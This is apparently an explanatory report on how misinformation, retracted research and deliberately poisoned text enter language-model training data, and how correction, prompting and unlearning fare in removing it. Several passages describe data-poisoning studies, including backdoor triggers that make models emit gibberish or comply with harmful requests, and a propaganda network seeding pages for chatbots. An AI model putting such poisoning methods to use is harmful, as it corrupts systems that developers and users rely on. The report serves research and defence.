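Real misinformation is usually less absurd than the false capitals used in experiments, and it often contains a true number. On 6 January 2020, police in the Australian state of New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people for bushfire-related offences since early November. According to the police statement, which the local newspaper The Beagle republished in *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020), the action ranged from cautions to criminal charges. Police had charged only 24 people for allegedly lighting fires deliberately.

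AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) describes some of the other cases. Police had acted against 53 people for allegedly ignoring a total fire ban and 47 for dropping a lit cigarette or match. One man had allegedly lit a fire in scrubland to cook food. A newspaper headline and a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. still helped spread the claim that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Timothy Graham and Tobias Keller wrote in The Conversation in January 2020 that about 300 Twitter accounts, many behaving suspiciously, had pushed the hashtag #ArsonEmergency before genuine users took up the story.

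Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Facebook posts that repeated this claim. The posts filled 100 short passages and made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers trained a second version on corrected posts and a third on neutral text in the same positions. The training data for all three also included true passages about other offences, which contained the legitimate figure of 183. They trained each version three times and gave each resulting model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings, for a total of 36 answers per version.

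They also asked each model how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether the reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure of 24 is below both thresholds, so a reply above either one would lead to a wrong decision.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged | Wrong threshold decisions |
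|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Ten of the 12 requests never mentioned arson, but they produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed eight false assertions.

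The models' figures also changed during training. Early on, the models trained on the misleading posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies, but by the end they did so in only three. Most of the early replies of 183 had become 133, which is also above both thresholds. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86, but the posts don't explain this rise, because wrong decisions rose more after neutral training, from 55 to 68. The posts may explain why there were more wrong decisions at both points than after neutral training.

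### Changing the number or the wording

The posts were wrong about both the number of people and what had happened to them. To test the two errors separately, the researchers wrote new training passages that combined the correct or incorrect number with the correct or incorrect description. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions.

| Number in training text | Description in training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
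|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models picked up the false description whether or not the number was right, and they picked up the false number from passages with the right description. They also gave the false description in place of the true one. Models trained on the "charged" wording mentioned charges in at least half of their answers, while those trained on the "arrested" wording never did. On the 12 original requests, the false wording had a similar but weaker effect.

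Correcting a single figure in a document can leave related false claims in place. Suppose the withdrawn bulletin also claims that burner fittings leak because technicians tighten them too little. If an editor replaces 60 with 16 but keeps that explanation, the training data still contains a false claim, and the model may later advise a technician to tighten a leaking fitting further.

Two people who didn't know which training a model had received agreed completely on which answers asserted arrests, so the labels are reliable. But the experiment used only one real story, a small model and 12 answers per combination, and how far the result extends to other claims is unknown.

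### Correcting the text before training

Correcting the bushfire posts before training mostly prevented the arson story but did not give the models an accurate account. Models trained on corrected posts often wrote that police had charged 14 people, and at the end of training no model in any version gave the correct figure, 24. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that exact numbers are especially hard to teach. In the oven company's case, a model may fail to learn 16 even if it has never trained on 60.

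Deleting the bad text would be easier than correcting it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two using bad medical advice, which makes models behave badly in unrelated situations when they are trained on it. The training data for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights mixed 6,849 bad answers with as many ordinary conversations. Epifano chose a quarter of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions.

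| Change before training | Misaligned answers, a quarter of bad answers changed | Misaligned answers, half of bad answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Deletion | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| Replacement | 19.5% | 14.1% |

Replacement also improved the model's answers to new medical questions much more than deletion did. Part of the benefit came from having more correct medical answers in the data. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new questions, the rate fell to 23.1%, between the rates for deletion and replacement. Rewording bad answers while keeping their advice brought no clear benefit.

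The study measured broad misbehaviour rather than belief in a particular claim, and most of the bad answers stayed in the data. If the company deleted every document with the wrong torque, its model could not learn 60 from them, but it would not have the right figure either. Replacing 60 with 16 in those documents would supply the right figure.

### Correcting the model afterwards

A company that discovers the error after finetuning has to start from a model that has already learned it. Tian and Rizoiu compared further training of their capital models on true statements about the affected countries with further training on the same amount of background text that never mentioned those countries.

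Background text did not remove the false capitals. In one set of runs, answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. True statements restored the correct direct answers, but their effect on decisions depended on how the false statements had entered the data.

In one version of the experiment, false statements replaced all the true ones about the affected countries. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons, but the program picked it on only 10.8% of boards, compared with 12.5% expected from random picks. Models that had trained only on true capitals before receiving the same correction reached 88.4%.

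The researchers measured the effect of the earlier false training with this difference, where G is accuracy in the game:

Δ = (G(false, corrected) − G(false, background)) − (G(true, corrected) − G(true, background))

The first word in each bracket gives the original training, and the second gives the further training. A negative Δ means that correction, compared with background text, lowered the scores of the models with false training more than those of the others. Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs.

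Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. Their detailed results suggest that the correction itself caused the bad decisions. Before it, the models with false capitals still scored 81.1 to 93.5% in the game. Afterwards, they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right. They failed even on questions where the true and false capitals required the same answer. They had not gone back to the false capital, which the program picked on only 25 of 825 boards. They seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question, and it isn't clear why this happened only to the models with false training.

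The way the correction was written may have contributed. O'Neill and colleagues taught models one fact and then ten more. The models correctly used the first fact only 8 to 9% of the time when the later facts were taught as repeated statements, compared with 44 to 48% when they were taught through varied examples. A correction that repeats a few sentences thousands of times might do similar harm. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the truthfully trained models received the same correction and kept playing well.

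The evidence for the collapse also comes from only three runs of one model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers had planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact, such as capitals and atomic numbers, but six failed a preliminary test of the game. In two of the other three, some models trained on true statements also played badly after further training, so the researchers could not attribute the poor play to the false statements.

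In the other version of the experiment, the false statements were mixed with true ones, as in an archive where some current bulletins give the right torque. Correction did much less harm in this version. The models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. They did better in some runs, and worse in others, than corrected models that had never seen false capitals.

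Even then, the false capitals left traces. The corrected models preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin than models without false training. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the models without false training. O'Neill and colleagues found similar traces of facts that models seemed to have forgotten. In 54 cases where a model failed every question about an earlier fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of its increase in log probability.

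Further training repaired broad misbehaviour more easily. Epifano took models that had learned from the bad medical advice and trained them briefly on correct answers, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 12.5 points more than training on the same amount of general conversation did. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections of the original bad answers. That is unlikely to hold for a single false figure, because a model trained on the correct torques for other fittings wouldn't learn that this one needs 16.

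Putting the true fact in the prompt fixed decisions without further training. In a small test with one corrected capital model, it raised correct picks from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44. Other prompts explained how the 183 legal actions differed from the charges for deliberate fires, without giving the numbers. With these prompts, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the misleading posts repeated the claim about arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of people charged.

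## Retracted and invented research in model answers

The oven company printed its warning on the same page as the bad advice, but a developer who collects scientific text for training can end up with many statements of a retracted finding and no warning near any of them.

### How the notice gets separated from the paper

A retraction notice is often published separately from the paper it retracts. In January 2024, the medical journal Cureus published *Retraction* (Al Furaikh, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024), which withdraws a case report about a rare cause of abdominal pain. The notice has its own entry in PubMed, a large database of medical papers, and identifies the report by its DOI, the permanent code that publishers give each article. A model that trains on both documents has little besides the shared title and DOI to connect them. It can learn to predict the notice without changing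 anything it learned from the report.

PubMed also marks the retracted paper's own entry, but outside the text. For *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) compiled 12,192 medical articles from PubMed and identified the retracted ones by the "publication type" field. A developer who extracts only titles and abstracts omits that field.

Another problem is that the publisher can't change copies of the paper made before the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, points out that a reader may consult an archived early version, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper. Web pages like these can also end up in training data.

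According to Chen and colleagues, researchers continue to cite many retracted articles without mentioning the retraction. Such a citation may state the finding as fact in one sentence, and a training set can contain dozens of these citations for every retraction notice. In the disclaimer experiments, by contrast, every document about a claim included a warning.

### Asking models about 161 retracted papers

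Thelwall tested whether three language models could identify retractions that they had a good chance of learning about. The test used 161 papers that had attracted unusual attention on social media and were retracted before October 2023. The models were OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1, all with training data that ran until at least mid-2024 and no access to the web. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked it to state whether the paper had been retracted, explain why, and copy out the notice.

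GPT OSS denied the retraction in 82% of cases, Gemma in 84% and DeepSeek in 88%. All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted. If they had answered independently at these rates, the expected overlap would be less than one paper. Thelwall concludes that the models had picked up some relevant information in training.

The models had not learned much detail, however. Gemma's answer was correct that a paper on superconductivity near room temperature had been retracted, but it listed the reasons as fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper had misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing, and readers had questioned the electrical resistance data.

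To find out how often models wrongly call an article retracted, Thelwall also tested them on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The models made 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text and 28 when given only the title and abstract. That is about one false claim per thousand usable answers, or fewer. Some of these claims included an invented retraction notice. In one such notice, the editors of a different journal said the article contained text, equations and figures copied from earlier papers.

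The eight journals also contained three articles whose titles did begin with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text in the prompt, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. The model in the disclaimer experiments could likewise interpret a warning that it was shown.

The models probably knew of more retractions than the denial rates suggest. Thelwall asked them to answer "from its title and abstract", and in many of the denials they said only that the text provided did not mention a retraction. A model that had learned of a retraction could still have given that answer by following the instruction literally. Models may also be reluctant to call a paper retracted. Chen and colleagues observed that models trained to follow instructions tend to classify every article as not retracted, which they attribute to caution about controversy. They measured performance with the F1 score,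 which combines the share of retracted articles a model finds with the share of the articles it calls retracted that really are. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 36.6 out of 100, while calling every article retracted would have scored about 47.

Some of the correct answers could have been guesses, though. Chen and colleagues finetuned a model of the same size on 10,000 labelled articles, and it averaged 76.2 on articles it had not seen. It used titles, abstracts and information about authors, institutions and journals, so these details evidently help predict retraction. Thelwall's models might have identified the same 14 papers because their sensational claims raised suspicion. The MDPI articles can't rule this out, since most are ordinary papers that raised no such suspicion. Equally famous unretracted papers would be a better comparison.

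The models were at least not detecting real mistakes. When Thelwall asked them for clear errors in the methods of the MDPI articles, Gemma reported some in at least 97% of each journal's articles, and GPT OSS in 58 to 95%. Errors that a model reports in nearly every article can't identify the ones that deserve retraction.

### Knowing the status and believing the finding

Thelwall asked about each paper's status, not its finding, and a model can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a model that never learned of the superconductivity paper's retraction might still answer that nobody has confirmed a superconductor of this kind, because it learned that from other texts. Another model might report the retraction when asked but recommend the material to an engineer who never mentions the paper. A model that never learned the finding will also deny the retraction, but that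 error does little harm.

A retraction does not prove the finding is false, either. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or because the authors had already published them elsewhere. The most accurate answer is often that the paper no longer counts as evidence, which is harder for a model to learn than a replacement figure like 16.

A researcher who wants to test whether a model believes a finding has to ask about it without naming the paper. Thelwall cites an earlier study with other colleagues as suggesting that open-weight models may never take a paper's retracted status into account when they answer a relevant question. The newer results don't settle whether such models have information about retractions and fail to use it, or lack the information. The difference matters in practice because a developer could prompt a model to check its memory for retractions before it answers, but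 this would help only if the memory contained them.

In natural cases, outsiders also can rarely tell whether a model trained on the retraction notice, because most developers don't publish their training data. A model that repeats a withdrawn finding may have trained on the paper alone, or on both the paper and the notice without connecting them. A developer could add the notice in the first case, but in the second it was already there and had no effect. Thelwall thinks the training data probably mentioned these retractions several times, because the papers were so prominent, but could not check this.

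### A disease that does not exist

We can be certain that no sound evidence supports an invented finding. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how web text ends up in language models' answers. She mentioned the disease in a few blog posts and wrote two fake preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. She described the project in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

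The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), presents a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about one person in 90,000. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024), describes a trial in which four weeks of blue light made the participants' eyelids pinker. The authors and their university are fictional, and Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The second paper's title mentions an "r-BS design". The blue light in its trial has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which people see as green to red, and one of the paper's funders is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain from *The Simpsons*.

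These clues are weaker than the warnings that Slocum and colleagues tested. Osmanovic Thunström recalls a statement in the methods that the entire paper was made up, but the second preprint contains no sentence that direct. It calls its participants "made-up" three times, in otherwise normal descriptions of recruitment, treatment and results. The abstracts contain no admission. The closest clue is the second abstract's mention of skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. Training only on abstracts would leave out the "made-up" participants and Sideshow Bob but keep a significant result with a p-value below 0.001.

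The preprint's web page did carry a notice that the paper was not peer-reviewed and, at the bottom, a note that the publisher was not responsible for the content. But every preprint lacks peer review, and the note covers all of the publisher's publications, so these warnings can't help a model predict which papers are false, unlike the random tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues linked to wrong definitions.

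Other researchers then cited the work. According to Osmanovic Thunström, a paper in a peer-reviewed journal described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström thinks made the disease look more credible to the models. At the least, there was now a text by real authors asserting that the disease exists.

When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and said that she spent a lot of time in front of screens and was thinking about buying blue-light glasses. They then suggested other conditions, including ordinary hyperpigmentation, and eventually bixonimania. Her answers had led them towards the invented condition, although a worried patient with the same symptoms might give similar answers.

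Scientific American describes the systems only as several popular chatbots. The interview does not give their versions, the number of conversations or how often each system named the disease. It shows that chatbots could give this answer, but it can't be used to compare them or estimate how often they give it.

### Training or live search

Osmanovic Thunström's explanation is that the models learned about bixonimania in pretraining. Developers pretrain models on the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007. In her account, the blogs and preprints entered that archive and nobody filtered them out. But she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time. A chatbot could have found the preprints with a search and summarised them, even if it had learned nothing about bixonimania in training.

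She says she noticed "immediately" that the systems had picked up the texts. That fits search better than training, because a new page usually takes months to get from the web through training into a released model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) cites the case, which Chris Stokel-Walker had reported in *Nature*, as a good example of trained models retaining outdated claims. It may be one, but Osmanovic Thunström's account in the interview doesn't establish that the claim was in a model's weights.

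Users also can't easily tell whether an answer came from a web search or from the model's training. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes how ChatGPT responded differently when researchers repeated a prompt that Wired had used shortly before. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so ChatGPT was probably inconsistent about when it searched. A chatbot that does search may still rely on what it learned in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* covers a study of 11 models, which found that results on search tests partly reflected knowledge from training.

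Two tests would help to separate the explanations. The first is to ask the same model about pink eyelids with search switched on and off. The second is to ask a model whose training data ended before 26 April 2024, when the first preprint went online. If that model named bixonimania, the name would almost certainly have come from search.

Whether a withdrawal can have any effect depends on whether a model finds the paper in a search or has already trained on it. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it. The page, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), now has a short statement about "fabricated and non-authentic content" in place of the abstract and the text. A chatbot that opens this page during a search will find the warning and no results to summarise. The withdrawal does not change a model that trained on the old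 page. If a developer trains the next model on both versions, the claims will be in one document and the warning in another.

### Removing a claim from the weights

A developer who learns of a retraction too late can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. This requires a forget set F, made of questions with the answers that the model should stop giving, and usually a retain set R with answers that it should keep. Paul and colleagues express the aim as minimising this sum:

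average over F of log p(a | q) + λ · average over R of [−log p(a | q)]

p(a | q) is the probability that the model assigns to answer a after question q. The first term is the training loss on the unwanted answers with its sign flipped, so it decreases as those answers become less likely. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, the answers the model should keep, and λ sets how much that set counts.

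The first part has no lower limit. When the probability of an unwanted answer drops from 90% to 10%, its logarithm falls from −0.11 to −2.30, and at 0.1% it is −6.91. Training can therefore keep changing the weights to suppress an answer the model would almost never give, which may damage other abilities.

The sum also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. If the oven company made the model unlearn the answer "60 newton metres", the lost probability would go to other numbers without favouring 16, whereas further training on true statements would favour it.

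Paul and colleagues built a benchmark called SciUnlearn to test whether unlearning removes a claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. They took papers from Dolma, a public dataset used to train the OLMo models. One part of the benchmark covers 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote eight questions about each: two multiple choice, two true or false, two fill-in-the-blank, and two that asked whether an assertion and a reason for it were true. The researchers split the questions about each claim into two sets, using one for unlearning and the other to check whether the claim was gone.

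The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, where "correct" means agreeing with the retracted claim. The related claims come from papers that the retracted papers cite, and the models should keep them. MMLU is the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier. Gradient difference follows the sum above directly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes an answer's probability down less hard once the answer has become much less likely than in the original model. This version also used a retain set.

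| Model and method | Set used for unlearning | Set 1 | Set 2 | Related claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, original | None | 87.94 | 84.61 | 87.33 | 58.75 |
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | Set 1 | 44.61 | 78.46 | 86.31 | 58.90 |
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | Set 2 | 54.87 | 44.10 | 68.32 | 56.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | None | 84.61 | 76.15 | 83.71 | 64.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | Set 1 | 67.94 | 75.38 | 84.95 | 64.71 |
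| Llama-3-8B, NPO | Set 1 | 33.07 | 12.82 | 66.17 | 51.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | Set 2 | 44.35 | 1.79 | 80.76 | 56.42 |

When the researchers used gradient difference on the first set, OLMo's score on those questions fell by almost half, but its score on differently phrased questions about the same claims fell by only about six points. An auditor who repeated the unlearned questions would think the claims were mostly gone, even though a user who phrased the question another way would usually still get the retracted finding. A probability-based forgetting score, which compares the model with the original, also showed this gap, at 3.53 for the questions used in unlearning and 0.15 for the others.

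Unlearning with the second set also lowered OLMo's score on the first set, from 87.94 to 54.87, but this drop looks more like general damage than removal of the retracted claims. OLMo lost 19 points on related claims that it should have kept, and the forgetting score was only 0.33 for questions outside the unlearning set, against 4.68 for those inside it.

Llama showed the broadest forgetting but also the largest drop in general performance. With NPO, its scores collapsed on both sets of questions, but its MMLU score also fell by about 14 points in one run and 8 in the other. On a similar set of medical papers, the same method lowered Llama's MMLU score from about 65 to 47 and 43. A company would be unlikely to accept that much damage to remove some retracted findings.

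Even Llama's collapse to 1.79% may not mean that it forgot the claims. A model that had forgotten them would have to guess, and it would be right about half the time on true-or-false questions. The same should hold for fill-in-the-blank questions, which offer two options in the published examples. Llama scored far below that, so it had either learned to avoid the right answer or stopped giving answers in a usable form. If it had learned to avoid the right answer, it would still need something in its weights that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. OLMo's 44.61% on the unlearned questions, by contrast, may already be close to guessing.

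Questions with two options have another drawback, which is that making one answer less likely makes the other more likely. One published example comes from a computer science paper, which claimed that a language tool became better in English and worse in other languages after finetuning on English job titles. One question states that the tool improved both in English and in other languages, and the correct answer is "False". Training the model away from "False" therefore teaches it a new false claim in place of the old one.

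Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress the trained wording. They found more forgetting when the unlearning set contained more rephrased questions about a claim, much as varied documents help to implant one. Preliminary tests with open-ended questions suggested that the effect extends somewhat beyond the fixed formats. The experiments used only models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The paper is inconsistent about whether the runs on retracted papers changed all the weights or used LoRA, which could affect how deeply they altered the model.

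The researchers used OLMo's own answers to decide which questions to keep, so the high starting scores do not measure how often models accept retracted findings. Llama's answers were not used in that selection, and it still scored 84.61 and 76.15. It may have been trained on the same papers, but many of the answers may also be easy to guess from general knowledge or from the wording. In that case, removing what the model learned from the paper would not be enough, because unlearning would have to make it reject a claim that is plausible for other reasons.

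The journals retracted these papers too late for Dolma's copies to carry a notice, so SciUnlearn covers claims that a model was trained on without a warning. Since Dolma is public, researchers could search it for retracted papers whose notices it does contain, and compare a model's answers about the two groups. If the model asserted findings from both groups equally often, the notices would have made no difference despite being in the training data.

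## How much false data it takes and how it gets in

The retracted papers are in Dolma because its developers collected scientific text, some of which later turned out to be unsound. Other false text is on the web because somebody wanted readers to believe it, and some may be there because somebody wanted a model to learn it. The training loss doesn't depend on why a sentence is false. But claims that arrive by these three routes differ in how often they are repeated and how much true text contradicts them, and both affect whether a model learns them.

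### Three routes into the training data

The oven company's problem is honest error, which even a carefully kept collection can contain. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 22 parts of the Pile, a public training dataset, by how easily outsiders could add misinformation to them. It classes Project Gutenberg's books, all published before 1919, as stable because nobody can corrupt a book that old. It also notes that the books may contain outdated medicine, so a model can still learn something false from a source that is safe from attackers.

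Text written by models adds new errors. If the company has a model turn its bulletins into questions and answers and the model once copies 16 as 18, the mistake affects one training example. A false entry in a widely used reference can spread much further. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman describes an engineer who asked three chatbots for maps of Ukraine, and all three coloured Crimea as Russian. The engineer traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign and supplies thousands of other maps and websites. Lautman considers the label part of a deliberate campaign, but a database could contain such an entry without anyone meaning to influence a model.

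The second route is web collection, in which developers pick up misleading material, such as the Australian bushfire posts, along with everything else. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million articles from state-controlled or state-influenced media in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training. Many of these articles are presumably accurate, but they tend to present their governments' positions. In some languages with little web text, they make up a large share of the collection, up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

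The third route is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately places false or harmful material where developers will collect it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies developers use. That would be about 0.27% of the data for the original OLMo model.

### What the poisoning experiments measured

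Alber and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, after replacing some of the training text with medical misinformation. They prompted the models with phrases such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment", and reviewed hundreds of the completions by hand. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

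In an experiment on vaccines, 2,000 false articles led to an almost 5% increase in harmful content, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*. The articles averaged about 600 tokens, for a total of about 1.2 million, or roughly 0.001% of the 104.7 billion tokens used for the larger model. The experiment measured a general tendency to write harmful passages about a subject, so it doesn't show how many articles a model needs before it believes one particular claim.

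The best-known figure is 250 documents, from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

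Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in finetuning, where the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents are enough to get information in general into a model of any size, although some reports, such as Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, state that they are. There is good reason to expect facts to behave differently from the trigger phrase. The trigger phrase is absent from the clean text, so more clean text does not directly contradict what the model learned about it. But Paris appears as the capital throughout clean text about France, and it appears more often in a larger dataset. Somebody who wanted a model to name Berlin as the capital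 would probably need more documents as the dataset grew.

The withdrawn torque of 60 newton metres is closer to the trigger in this respect, because general web pages mixed into the archive would not contradict it. But 250 still isn't necessarily the right number for the oven company, because learning to produce gibberish after a phrase is different from learning a torque value.

Two other experiments tested factual claims without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned conversations. These always took the same side in each of 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The poisoned models favoured the chosen answers more often than clean models did, even after further training had turned them into assistants.

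A share of 0.1% here amounts to 100 million tokens, or a million per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. In the experiments with synthetic documents, models typically began to follow a false claim after 1 to 5 million tokens, so the two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001%, but only for a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish.

For *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 well-known facts. They varied how many of the statements were false:

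| Share of statements that were false | Cases in which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55% |

True statements seem to offer considerable protection. However, training length was fixed, so a higher share of false statements also meant more of them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more false statements from the effect of fewer true ones.

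The models' preferences tended to shift abruptly after long periods of little change. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 per fact. That is far less than the million tokens per comparison in the other experiment, but this training text covered only the 52 facts, and the test only compared two possible answers.

### Counts, shares and repetitions

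Researchers report these amounts as a number of documents, a share of the data, or the number of times a model trains on a claim. Suppose the oven company has 20,000 bulletins, and two give the torque as 60 while two give it as 16. The table shows how each measure changes when the company changes its training data.

| Training data | Documents with 60 | Share of all documents | Times the model trains on 60 | Share of torque statements that give 60 |
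|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bulletins, once | 2 | 0.01% | 2 | 50% |
| The bulletins and 180,000 web pages, once | 2 | 0.001% | 2 | 50% |
| The bulletins, ten times | 2 | 0.01% | 20 | 50% |
| The bulletins and 16 more that give 16, once | 2 | 0.01% | 2 | 10% |

Adding 16 bulletins with the correct torque figure is probably more useful than adding web pages. The web pages make the false figure ten times rarer as a share of all documents, but they contain nothing about the torque. The bulletins hardly change that share, but they reduce the false share of statements about the torque from a half to a tenth. The company can't estimate a belief rate from the percentages in *Layer of Truth*, though, because the models in that paper trained on many more statements about each fact.

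Repetition needs its own column because two documents repeated ten times are less varied than 20 different ones. The number of documents is also an ambiguous measure because documents differ in length. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, nearly three times the length of the medical articles.

Which measure matters also depends on the outcome. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text affects a model's general ability to predict clean text. They measured this ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For a corrupted share ε, the damage approximately followed

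P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

where P is perplexity and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a were 1, doubling the corrupted share would double the damage, and if a were 2, it would quadruple it. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

The share of corrupted text is therefore the natural measure for general damage, even though the number of documents mattered most for a trigger. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares than studies of attacks do. A handful of bulletins with a wrong torque value would barely affect perplexity, just as the medical misinformation did not show up in the benchmark scores.

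### The dispute over the Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the most disputed case is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of its sites in February 2024, and that investigators later counted over 3.6 million articles from that year alone. The sites appeal so little to human readers that investigators suspected they were meant for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

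Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, audited ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder, and the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers.

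Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They repeatedly gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting against the chatbots some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

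Their explanation is that chatbots run into data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. All 34 citations came from narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. This is good evidence that the lack of competing pages matters. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because somebody could deliberately invent a story that no reliable page covers. Lawfare's position is that some errors come from data voids and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

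Both sides also talk about training data when the effect may come from search. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, and a citation shows what a chatbot found, not what its weights contain. In the detailed results from Alyukov and colleagues, Google's Gemini supported false claims most often, but almost all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used Pravda links to do so, so the other 17 must have drawn on different pages or on what the models had learned in training.

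Later checks have also given mixed results. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an informal retest of NewsGuard prompts in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false claims and linked to fact-checkers. Centrum.cz reports that the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda named as a source in two of 30 queries. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

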